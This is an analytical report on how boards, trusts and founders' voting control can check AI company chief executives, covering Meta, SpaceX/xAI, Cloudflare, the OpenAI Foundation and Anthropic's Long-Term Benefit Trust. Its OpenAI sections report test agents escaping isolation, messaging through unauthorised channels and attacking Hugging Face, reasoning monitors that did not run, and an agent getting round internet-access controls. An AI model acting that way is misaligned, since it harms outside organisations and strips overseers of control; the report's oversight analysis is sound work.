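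Directors could also reach the same conclusion by being very pessimistic about Gray, without being hopeful about the company's collapse. If they believe his company is worth only 10 to the mission while he runs it, the original 20 after a walkout is an improvement. But the estimate of 10 would rest largely on what he said at dinner, and a director who already wants him gone will find it easy to lower the number.

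The calculation also leaves out the possibility that directors reverse the dismissal, as they did at OpenAI. Staff usually threaten to leave before they go, which gives directors time to do this. Suppose a reversal leaves the same executive in charge with a weaker board, and is worth 50. If the directors will always reverse in time, dismissal looks worthwhile so long as the chance of a revolt is below 80%. But if the staff know that the directors will give in, they have more reason to threaten, and the chance of a revolt goes up.

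A director who sincerely accepts the figure of 70 can't be threatened in this way, so other directors have a reason to claim that they accept it too. However, Toner's remark about OpenAI's destruction did not make the company's executives back down.

### Founders who hold the votes

Some chief executives have enough votes to fill board seats without much bargaining. A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Founders often keep control through dual-class stock, which gives their shares more votes than the public's. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Anthropic's founders control most general votes through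 Founder LLC, but the trust elects most of the directors.

Founder control is not necessarily bad for a company's mission. In Analysis Group's *Corporate Control, Executive Incentives, And Board Oversight* (2026), the Stanford accounting professor David Larcker says it can protect a company from short-term market pressure. That protection would help a founder who wanted to spend an extra year on safety. Larcker thinks the danger grows with the gap between a founder's votes and his financial stake, because he can then pursue benefits for himself while other people bear more of the cost. The same gap would also make it easier for a founder with no selfish motive to pursue unusual plans for humanity.

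Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, which is spending heavily on AI. Meta's directors can dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then vote them out and replace them with people who would reappoint him.

SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, told investors that Musk can be removed from the board, or as chief executive and chair, only by a vote of the holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports that he holds about 94% of those shares and controls roughly 85% of all votes. In Wang and Binnie's *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (2026), the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calls the provision uncommon. Founders who control a company usually let the board dismiss the chief executive and rely on their power to replace the board.

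If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, someone else would have legal authority over the company until he replaced them, and that might be enough time to stop a dangerous launch. But if Gray held Musk's shares, his directors could not dismiss him, even if they listened to the recording and agreed unanimously that he should go.

SpaceX's other stockholders can do little about Musk's control of the company. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law lets a company block lawsuits by stockholders who together own less than 3% of its stock. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 3% of SpaceX is worth about $45 billion. SpaceX also requires investors to arbitrate disputes, which prevents them from bringing a class action. Musk once described a different ideal for Tesla, his car company, saying he wanted enough control to keep it on a good course, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown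 out if I go crazy".

xAI once had a public purpose in its legal form. Musk set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to a PBC, and CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024. Keeping it would probably not have made Musk any easier to remove, since whoever has the votes still chooses the directors.

### What an independent director can still do

Directors who cannot dismiss a founder have the most influence when the founder wants something from the company. In Delaware, a controlling stockholder's deal with the company can avoid a fairness review if disinterested directors or stockholders approve it, as an interested officer's deal can. A controller who is buying out all the other stockholders needs both approvals. The founder therefore has a good reason to ask for the independent directors' approval, and they can refuse or set conditions. For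 example, they could approve a share plan he wanted only if a committee he did not control gained the power to halt a model's release.

In October 2026, Meta's directors approved a plan to give every stockholder one new nonvoting Class C share for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then sell up to half his stake over time and keep his voting control, according to Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg*. Plaintiffs in related lawsuits estimate that his first sales alone could bring him nearly $24 billion, as Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme* reports.

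Investors who sued, including California's teachers' pension fund, claim that the board gave in to undue pressure from Zuckerberg. Meta says the new shares would help it pay for AI, and it will defend the plan at a trial due to begin on April 19, 2027. It has agreed not to issue the shares before the trial ends, which also delays a planned $60 billion stock sale, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta, then called Facebook, dropped a similar plan in 2017 shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

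Outside such deals, an independent director has weaker tools. She can ask for written answers, record her objections in the minutes and try to persuade her colleagues. She can also resign. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, so she could at least warn the public. But she can do this only once, and the founder would help choose her replacement.

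Independent directors would have little leverage over a founder like Gray, who does not want to sell his shares or lease the company a building he owns. If he never needs their approval for anything personal, they have nothing to bargain with.

### The Cloudflare committee

Directors can also waste the influence they have. In October 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, blocked a plan to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. His ruling describes in unusual detail how a committee of independent directors can end up working for the people it is supposed to bargain with.

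Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, who founded Cloudflare, held 60% of the votes in 2021. By June 2026 their share had fallen to 50.3%, because they had sold stock and the company had issued more, and they were on course to lose their majority by December. Under the company's restructuring plan, they would exchange their ten-vote shares for ordinary shares and a new kind of preferred stock that carried nine votes but almost no economic value. They could then sell most of their financial stake and keep their votes. Two stockholders claimed in lawsuits that the founders could stay in control with stakes as low as 2%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026).

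Cloudflare's board had asked three independent directors to negotiate. *Lessons On Director Independence From In Re Cloudflare* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) lists friendly ties between two of them and the founders. Karim Lakhani had taught both founders at Harvard Business School and stayed at Prince's home in Lisbon. Scott Sandell had attended Prince's wedding, and his investment firm had made more than $3 billion from Cloudflare.

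The committee hired its own lawyers and bankers, met 18 times in six months and produced hundreds of pages of minutes. But the National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* reports that evidence in court showed committee members, the founders and friendly directors had been exchanging Signal messages set to delete automatically. One chat's title was a picture of a bus, which the judge took to mean that everyone should get on board. The committee's bankers wrote that they needed to "figure out the narrative". One member used an AI chatbot to research only the benefits of founder control.

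Over dinner in Lisbon, a committee member told Prince, without the other members' permission, that the committee would agree to the founders' terms. When its next offer fell short, Prince sent angry texts late at night, called the member a liar and threatened to resign. Two directors outside the committee then intervened, and one of the main terms was settled as Prince had said he expected.

This is close to the third step in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. The directors valued Prince, he threatened to leave, and they gave him more power over the company. The plan went to the stockholders in June 2026, and the founders' votes alone were enough to pass it. Less than 18% of the other voting power supported it.

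The judge blocked the plan because the stockholders could probably show that the committee had tried to placate the founders and so had not acted in good faith. He did not rule that the directors were too friendly with the founders to serve. Under a 2025 change to Delaware law, there is a strong presumption that directors of a listed company are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. He asked only whether a reasonable board could have trusted the two directors, and decided that it could.

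Other courts have also been slow to find directors too close to a founder. In November 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over a pay package worth up to $5.2 billion for Jeff Green, who ran the advertising technology company The Trade Desk and controlled most of its votes. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Chancery Court's Dismissal In Trade Desk Derivative Suit* explains that the lower court had found that only one of four disputed directors, who worked for Green, lacked independence.

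Friendship is therefore a weak legal objection to a director, even though it may affect her decisions. The Cloudflare stockholders had more success challenging what the committee had done, but they needed private messages, many of which had already disappeared. A committee that was equally eager to please but more careful about what it wrote down might have escaped that challenge.

The ruling is also preliminary. On November 3, 2026, Laster asked the Delaware Supreme Court about the test for good faith, including whether judges should assess the directors together or one by one, according to Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026). If his order stands and the founders' share keeps falling, other stockholders will be able to outvote them. Those stockholders would need to be almost unanimous at first, because the founders would still hold nearly half the votes.

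## How the OpenAI Foundation has overseen the company since October 2025

Unlike Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, Sam Altman has no controlling block of votes at OpenAI. He reportedly took no stock when the company restructured in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If the directors dismissed him, he could not vote in new ones to reappoint him. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has the power to choose the company's directors, but Altman sits on the Foundation's board.

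### From the Foundation to the chief executive

The Foundation's power over OpenAI Group's directors, who choose the chief executive, comes from OpenAI's Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic has an unrelated stock of the same name.)

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose the restructuring only after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions. Delaware's Statement of No Objection has very similar terms, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises.

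Before the restructuring, the OpenAI nonprofit managed the business itself, and in 2023 its board dismissed Altman directly. In May 2025, while the new structure was being negotiated, Not For Private Gain noted reports that it was still undecided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors or executives. The final conditions mention only directors. Unless OpenAI Group's charter or bylaws give the Foundation power over officers, it could not dismiss Altman directly, just as Philippe Buhannic could not dismiss TradingScreen's chief executive. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors would have to dismiss him, and the Foundation could replace some of them if they refused.

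### Why only one of the powers is "sole"

The California memorandum gives the Foundation "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but omits the word "sole" when it gives the Foundation the power to remove them. Delaware's announcement makes the same distinction. Transformer incorrectly reported that the Foundation had the sole power to do both.

The Foundation's power to remove directors is not called "sole" because other stockholders can remove them too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, under which a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove a director. But stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

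Getting two-thirds would be hard. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal, the other stockholders need 66.7 of their 74 percentage points, or 90% of their shares, which they could not reach without Microsoft.

Stockholders would not gain control even if they won a vote to remove directors. OpenAI Group has nine directors, so stockholders can remove at most three a year. If five directors voted to dismiss Altman and stockholders then removed three of the five, the remaining six would include Altman and three allies, who could reappoint him by four votes to two. But only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. If it promptly appointed three people who agreed with the dismissal, they would restore the majority of five,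 and the stockholders would have to wait a year to try again.

The stockholders' removal power therefore mainly punishes directors, and it would work best when the Foundation was too divided to fill the empty seats. A director who wants to keep her seat might still consider the risk of removal before voting. For this reason, Not For Private Gain argued that giving stockholders any removal power weakens the Foundation's control, although it also said the annual limit prevented gross abuse.

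### How overlapping boards would vote on Altman

All nine of OpenAI Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's board: Altman, Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. The Foundation's other two directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

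Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems aligned with human interests, and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before its deadline for having a second director who was not on both boards.

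The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, called this the bare minimum. The arithmetic of a vote to dismiss Altman suggests that the second director could matter a good deal, even though two out of eleven looks trivial. The table assumes that everyone attends, that a simple majority of each board decides, that Altman votes for himself, and that Kolter and Christiano both want him dismissed.

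| Board | Directors | Votes needed | Dual-board directors who must vote against Altman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Group | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Foundation, before Christiano joined | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Foundation, since Christiano joined | 11 | 6 | 4 |

If four of OpenAI Group's directors wanted to dismiss Altman and four wanted to keep him, he would survive by five to four with his own vote. The four who lost could now take the matter to the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano would give them six votes out of eleven. The Foundation could then replace Altman on OpenAI Group's board, and the new board could dismiss him as chief executive by five votes to four. With only Kolter on their side, the four would have tied five to five and failed.

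This would be extraordinary, because six people would be overruling five colleagues, most of whom they would continue to meet on two boards. Altman sits on both, so he would probably hear about it in time to lobby undecided directors. At least four of the directors who see the business most closely, and who approved its plans, would still have to turn against him.

Directors who sit on both boards may also have to reach different conclusions on each about whether Altman should stay. Suppose one thinks Altman is excellent for stockholders but somewhat bad for the mission, because he favours a few rich customers over the wider public. On OpenAI Group's board, she may balance stockholders' interests against the mission and vote to keep him. On the Foundation's board, where her duty is to the mission, she should then vote to replace the directors who kept him, including herself.

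Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could do this consistently. It argued that if most of them were loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the Foundation's power over directors would be "effectively meaningless". The conditions require dual-board directors to take annual training on their two sets of duties. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company these directors oversee, deliver the training.

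OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit. The outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew too little about the company, and a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on what OpenAI Group chose to report. Directors who sit on both boards hear everything that OpenAI Group's board hears, but they have usually helped make the decisions they are later supposed to judge.

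Before Christiano joined, six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company Quora, Vélez's bank Nubank and Vince's bank BNY are major OpenAI customers. Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund, and Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies.

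This means that directors who would lose a lot if OpenAI's business collapsed would probably cast the deciding votes. It does not show that any particular director would protect Altman. A customer can want a different chief executive, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### Decisions on which only the mission counts

The memorandum required OpenAI to put the mission-only rule for "safety and security issues" in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. The rule excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

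The Foundation is itself a stockholder, with a stake worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and close to $200 billion by September 2026, on Not For Private Gain's estimate. On a natural reading of the rule, directors must ignore the value of those shares too, even though the Foundation plans to spend the money on charity. An executive could not then justify a risky early launch by arguing that the profits would pay for cures. The temptation to consider those profits remains, however. The Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and Not For Private Gain worried that this would bias decisions about releasing models towards speed.

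It is less clear when the rule covers the dismissal of a chief executive. Suppose the directors discover that he released a model without a required safety review, and they expect dismissing him to cut the company's value by $300 billion. If this is a safety issue, they must disregard that loss. They may still consider whether his staff would follow him to a company with weaker safeguards, because that affects the mission. If they want to dismiss him for hiding an investment in a supplier, the ordinary balance probably applies.

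Gray, who has broken no safety rule, falls somewhere between the two. But whether he would stop a model that was escaping human control is surely a safety question, and directors who dismissed him over it could argue that the share price was not theirs to consider. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security", and calls on the company to publish the relevant contract.

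### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation can stop a dangerous release without replacing anyone. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

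The committee was much closer to management when it began in May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors on it. He left that September, when the board made it an independent oversight committee under Kolter. OpenAI has not published the board resolution from that month that sets out the committee's authority.

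Under the conditions set by the attorneys general, the committee's chair, Kolter, may not sit on OpenAI Group's board but can attend all of its board and committee meetings. He must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get on AI safety. This gives him unusually good access to information for an outsider, although he learns only what somebody has decided to tell the board.

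The committee's clearest power is over the release of models. It also oversees safety practices in "model development", and a right to require safety measures would presumably include stopping a dangerous training run. But the memorandum describes measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, which could be read to mean that the committee can do no more than halt a release. This matters because an AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

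The committee has used its power at least a little. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's account of the committee delaying models is the best public evidence that somebody other than the chief executive can slow OpenAI down. However, he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether this was before or after the restructuring. OpenAI's lack of resistance could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays the company could easily accept. A request that Altman opposed, and that made OpenAI lose a lead over Anthropic, would be a much harder test.

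### Who does the committee's work

The September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. Its authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and for Encode AI, groups that campaigned against the restructuring, and they were looking for faults. But they also credited the Foundation with good hires for its charitable work and called the committee's delays encouraging.

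The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive at the time of the review. The hires it announced were for grant-making and general operations. The committee's members are all part-time directors, who are supposed to oversee the safety practices of a company with thousands of employees.

OpenAI has suggested that safety work happens outside the Foundation. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". He had a point about research, since the Foundation doesn't need a second laboratory. But oversight requires people who can read a test report and notice when tests are missing. The Foundation may have such people without having announced them.

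The conditions require OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about how much the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. Kolter and Christiano could ask for ten full-time investigators, for example, but if OpenAI Group refused, they would need the support of at least four of the directors who sit on both boards.

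Christiano would probably be a demanding overseer. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify. He kept a role at the US government's AI testing centre, where he is to stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI, but that restriction should not affect his votes on the Foundation's board.

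### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unauthorized channel, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had not released the models involved, so the committee's final review before release could not have caught the problem.

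Warning signs had been accumulating for two months, according to Not For Private Gain's review, which draws on OpenAI's own reports. The agents began sending unauthorised messages on May 12, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of them that month but did not understand what they meant. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests on July 7.

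The attack followed within days and lasted a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21 and said that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would oversee its investigation.

July 21 is therefore the earliest date on which the committee is publicly known to have been involved. Nobody has said publicly whether it heard about the messages in May, the advice in June or the crash in July. Sizov (2026) wrote in September, in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the incidents.

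Where oversight failed depends on what the committee knew and when. If its members learned in June that agents were behaving suspiciously and accepted the advice to carry on, they misjudged the danger. If nobody told them until July, the information reached them too late, and they could not use their right to approve safety decisions because they did not know there was a decision to make.

The second explanation seems more likely for May, when OpenAI's own engineers did not understand what they were seeing and so could hardly have warned the directors. June is more awkward for OpenAI, because somebody had by then considered stopping the tests and decided against it. One full-time member of the committee's staff, sitting in the right meeting, might have reported that decision to Kolter the same afternoon. It is unclear whether Kolter would have overruled the engineers.

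The attack alone does not prove that the Foundation is a bad overseer. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems in 2026, though it argued that OpenAI's incident was the most serious. Anthropic has a different structure and Meta has no mission-bound board, so the difficulty of containing these models is probably part of the cause. But OpenAI has admitted that its monitors for the models' reasoning "did not run" on the tests involved, and a safety committee could reasonably insist on checking that the monitors are switched on.

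On November 16, 2026, California sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

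No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the state had singled OpenAI out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which study the behaviour of AI models. The assessors could give the committee information from outside OpenAI's management, if it receives their findings directly.

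### Who decided to pause

OpenAI slowed its work at least twice after the attack. In August, as it described in *When progress requires pacing*, it paused some training for two weeks and slowed the scaling of some of its most advanced runs. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

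These expensive decisions would be strong evidence of the Foundation's oversight if the Foundation made them, but OpenAI has not made clear who did. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, says "we paused" in September "at a real competitive cost". The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* notes that the essay is credited to Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. "We" could mean that Altman decided and told the committee afterwards, that the committee ordered the pause and he complied, or that everyone agreed in one meeting.

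OpenAI had ample reason for the September pause even without the influence of Christiano, who had joined the committee about two weeks earlier. An agent in a training run had just got round the company's controls on internet access, and the company was facing intense public criticism.

A pause that Altman chose freely is still good news about safety, but it isn't evidence of whether the board can check him. When the chief executive already wants to stop, his stopping doesn't show whether the board would have dared to force him. Directors learn how strong their power is only when he wants to continue.

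The SSC presumably approved the release of the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, since Sizov reported that the committee has the final say on releases. OpenAI had by then classified Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The framework left the safeguards for critical models to a later update. OpenAI promised that update in August but had not published it when it classified Astra, according to Not For Private Gain, which complained that the company was improvising.

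OpenAI imposed safeguards on Astra, including isolated testing and restricted network access. Without a written standard, the committee's members had to rely on whatever technical help they had to judge safeguards that OpenAI's staff had designed for this case. The safeguards may have been good, and the committee may have had sound reasons to accept them.

Such a committee would have no reason to object to Gray, because it reviews models and safeguards, and his are in order. OpenAI's November essay might embarrass him, since it promises that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Directors could ask Gray whether he agreed, and if he said no, they would have grounds to act. But he could lie, or he could publish a different essay, since this one is signed by executives and is not part of the certificate.

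### The missing report and the share offering

OpenAI Group must report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. None had appeared by the September review, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to cover when the committee had used its authority, what the committee had learned about the security incidents and when, and what staff it had. Those dates would resolve much of the uncertainty about the Hugging Face attack and the pauses.

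OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It filed paperwork in June 2026 and now expects to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July, and *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) links their appointments to the listing. Their experience of running large financial companies is useful to a board preparing to face public investors, but they do not obviously add to its knowledge of AI safety.

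A listing would not necessarily weaken the Foundation's formal control. As long as the Foundation, a charity, keeps its Class N stock, OpenAI Group would be a controlled company. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to make any change to its certificate of incorporation that would disproportionately harm the Class N rights, or to issue most new stock that can vote on directors. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a material reduction in those rights.

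The Foundation's share of the ordinary votes will probably shrink, though, as OpenAI sells new stock. Not For Private Gain estimated that its 26% could already have fallen to about 22.3% after a funding round in March 2026. At that level, the other stockholders would need 86% of their own shares to remove a director over the Foundation's objection, compared with 90% before. If its stake fell to 10%, they would need 74%. Public investors rarely agree that widely, but they might if a board dismissed a popular chief executive and the share price halved.

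The committee's approval right is less secure than the power to appoint directors, because it depends on a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The two could amend that contract before or after the listing. The Foundation would have to notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. But nine people sit on the boards of both parties, and on the Foundation's board they can outvote Kolter and Christiano nine to two.

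## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace a chief executive

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose most of the company's directors, but none of them sits on the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board they oversee. Anthropic's trustees have no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes from the company's prospectus, so they would have to find directors willing to do it.

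### The trustees

Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, and in late October 2026 it had four. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, filled one of two vacancies in October, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

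When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees hold no equity, take no share of profits and receive pay only for their time. If dismissing the chief executive cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, stockholders would lose about $150 billion at the share offering price, and the trustees would lose no money. OpenAI's outside directors also owned no shares in 2023, but they gave way when employees, many of whom did own shares, threatened to leave.

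Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical blog post from 2024. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with the company". Consultation is weaker than a veto, but it lets a chief executive argue against a candidate who might be hard on him. The short terms could strengthen or weaken the check on the chief executive, because they let trustees soon replace a colleague who does no work or one who keeps asking awkward questions.

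Trustees can move into Anthropic's management. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026, as the terms of two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, ended (CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*). Later that year he became Anthropic's first global affairs chief (Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief*). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive, even if she owns no stock. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before taking such a job would weaken that reason.

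### From one director to a majority

Anthropic created the trust's special shares, Class T, when it closed a funding round in 2023. Morley and colleagues explained that the shares would let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. In spring 2024, the trust elected one of five directors. Under the schedule at that time, it would elect two from July and three, a majority, from November.

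The trust took much longer than that to fill a majority of the seats. It appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025 (Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025)). The directors it had appointed became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which by then had seven seats. If the 2024 schedule still applied, the trust had been entitled to a majority for about 17 months.

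A majority of seven is four, but *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (R&D World, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had publicly attributed only three appointments to the trust. The three were Hastings, Narasimhan and Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. The fourth was probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reached that conclusion by elimination, using the company's charter to work out who elected everyone else. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first thought the same but later decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister.

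If Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, was one of the trust's four directors, the trustees would probably have had to replace her before they could expect a majority to dismiss him. The charter supports loops' version, in which common stockholders elected both her and Dario Amodei.

The trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22, and loops presumes he left because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on October 7.

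### A vote on the October 2026 board

According to loops, this was the board shortly before the share offering:

| Who elects | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacant seat |
| Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi |

Suppose Gray, who hopes machines will succeed us, were chief executive and held Dario Amodei's board seat. After listening to the recording of his dinner, the trust's three directors want to dismiss him, but the other three, including Gray, want to keep him. If all six attend, a dismissal needs four votes, so a three-to-three vote fails. Gray's side could also block a vote by staying away. A Delaware board's default quorum is a majority of all its seats, normally including vacant ones, so the trust's three directors could not hold a valid meeting alone.

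The charter also let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Gray would surely have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but he wouldn't need the extra vote, because a tied motion fails and leaves him in office. The tie-break would help him when he wanted the board to approve something, such as an early launch that the trust's three directors opposed.

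The trustees could deal with both problems by filling the vacant seat. If they agreed that Gray should go, a replacement would take four steps:

1. The trustees elect a fourth director.
2. They ask the four where they stand, and remove and replace any who would keep Gray.
3. The four propose his dismissal at a board meeting and win by four votes to three.
4. The board appoints a successor, and Gray stays on as an ordinary director, because common stockholders elected him and the trust cannot remove him.

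The trustees could not order the directors to dismiss Gray. Directors owe their duties to the company and its purpose, and must make up their own minds about him. A newly elected director might look at the evidence and decide that the trustees were wrong.

Even so, the power to replace directors makes a dismissal much more likely. Suppose each of the four directors has an independent 70% chance of favouring it. One reluctant director is enough to save Gray, and all four agree only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Now suppose each of five trustees also has an independent 70% chance of favouring dismissal, a simple majority is enough, and any director they elect will vote as they expect. At least three of the five favour dismissal about 84% of the time, and those three can replace one reluctant director.

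With only four trustees, three still have to agree, and the chance falls to about 65%. A vacancy on the trust therefore weakens the check, as a vacancy on the board does. Real trustees would be less independent than assumed here, since they read the same reports and talk to each other. The true figures would also depend on the trust's voting rules.

Replacing directors also takes time and warns the chief executive. OpenAI's directors gave Sam Altman only a few minutes' notice when they fired him in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees removed two directors and their replacements asked for a week to study the evidence, Gray would have that week to call investors, senior engineers and the other directors. The trust could avoid this only by having four directors in place who already agreed to remove Gray.

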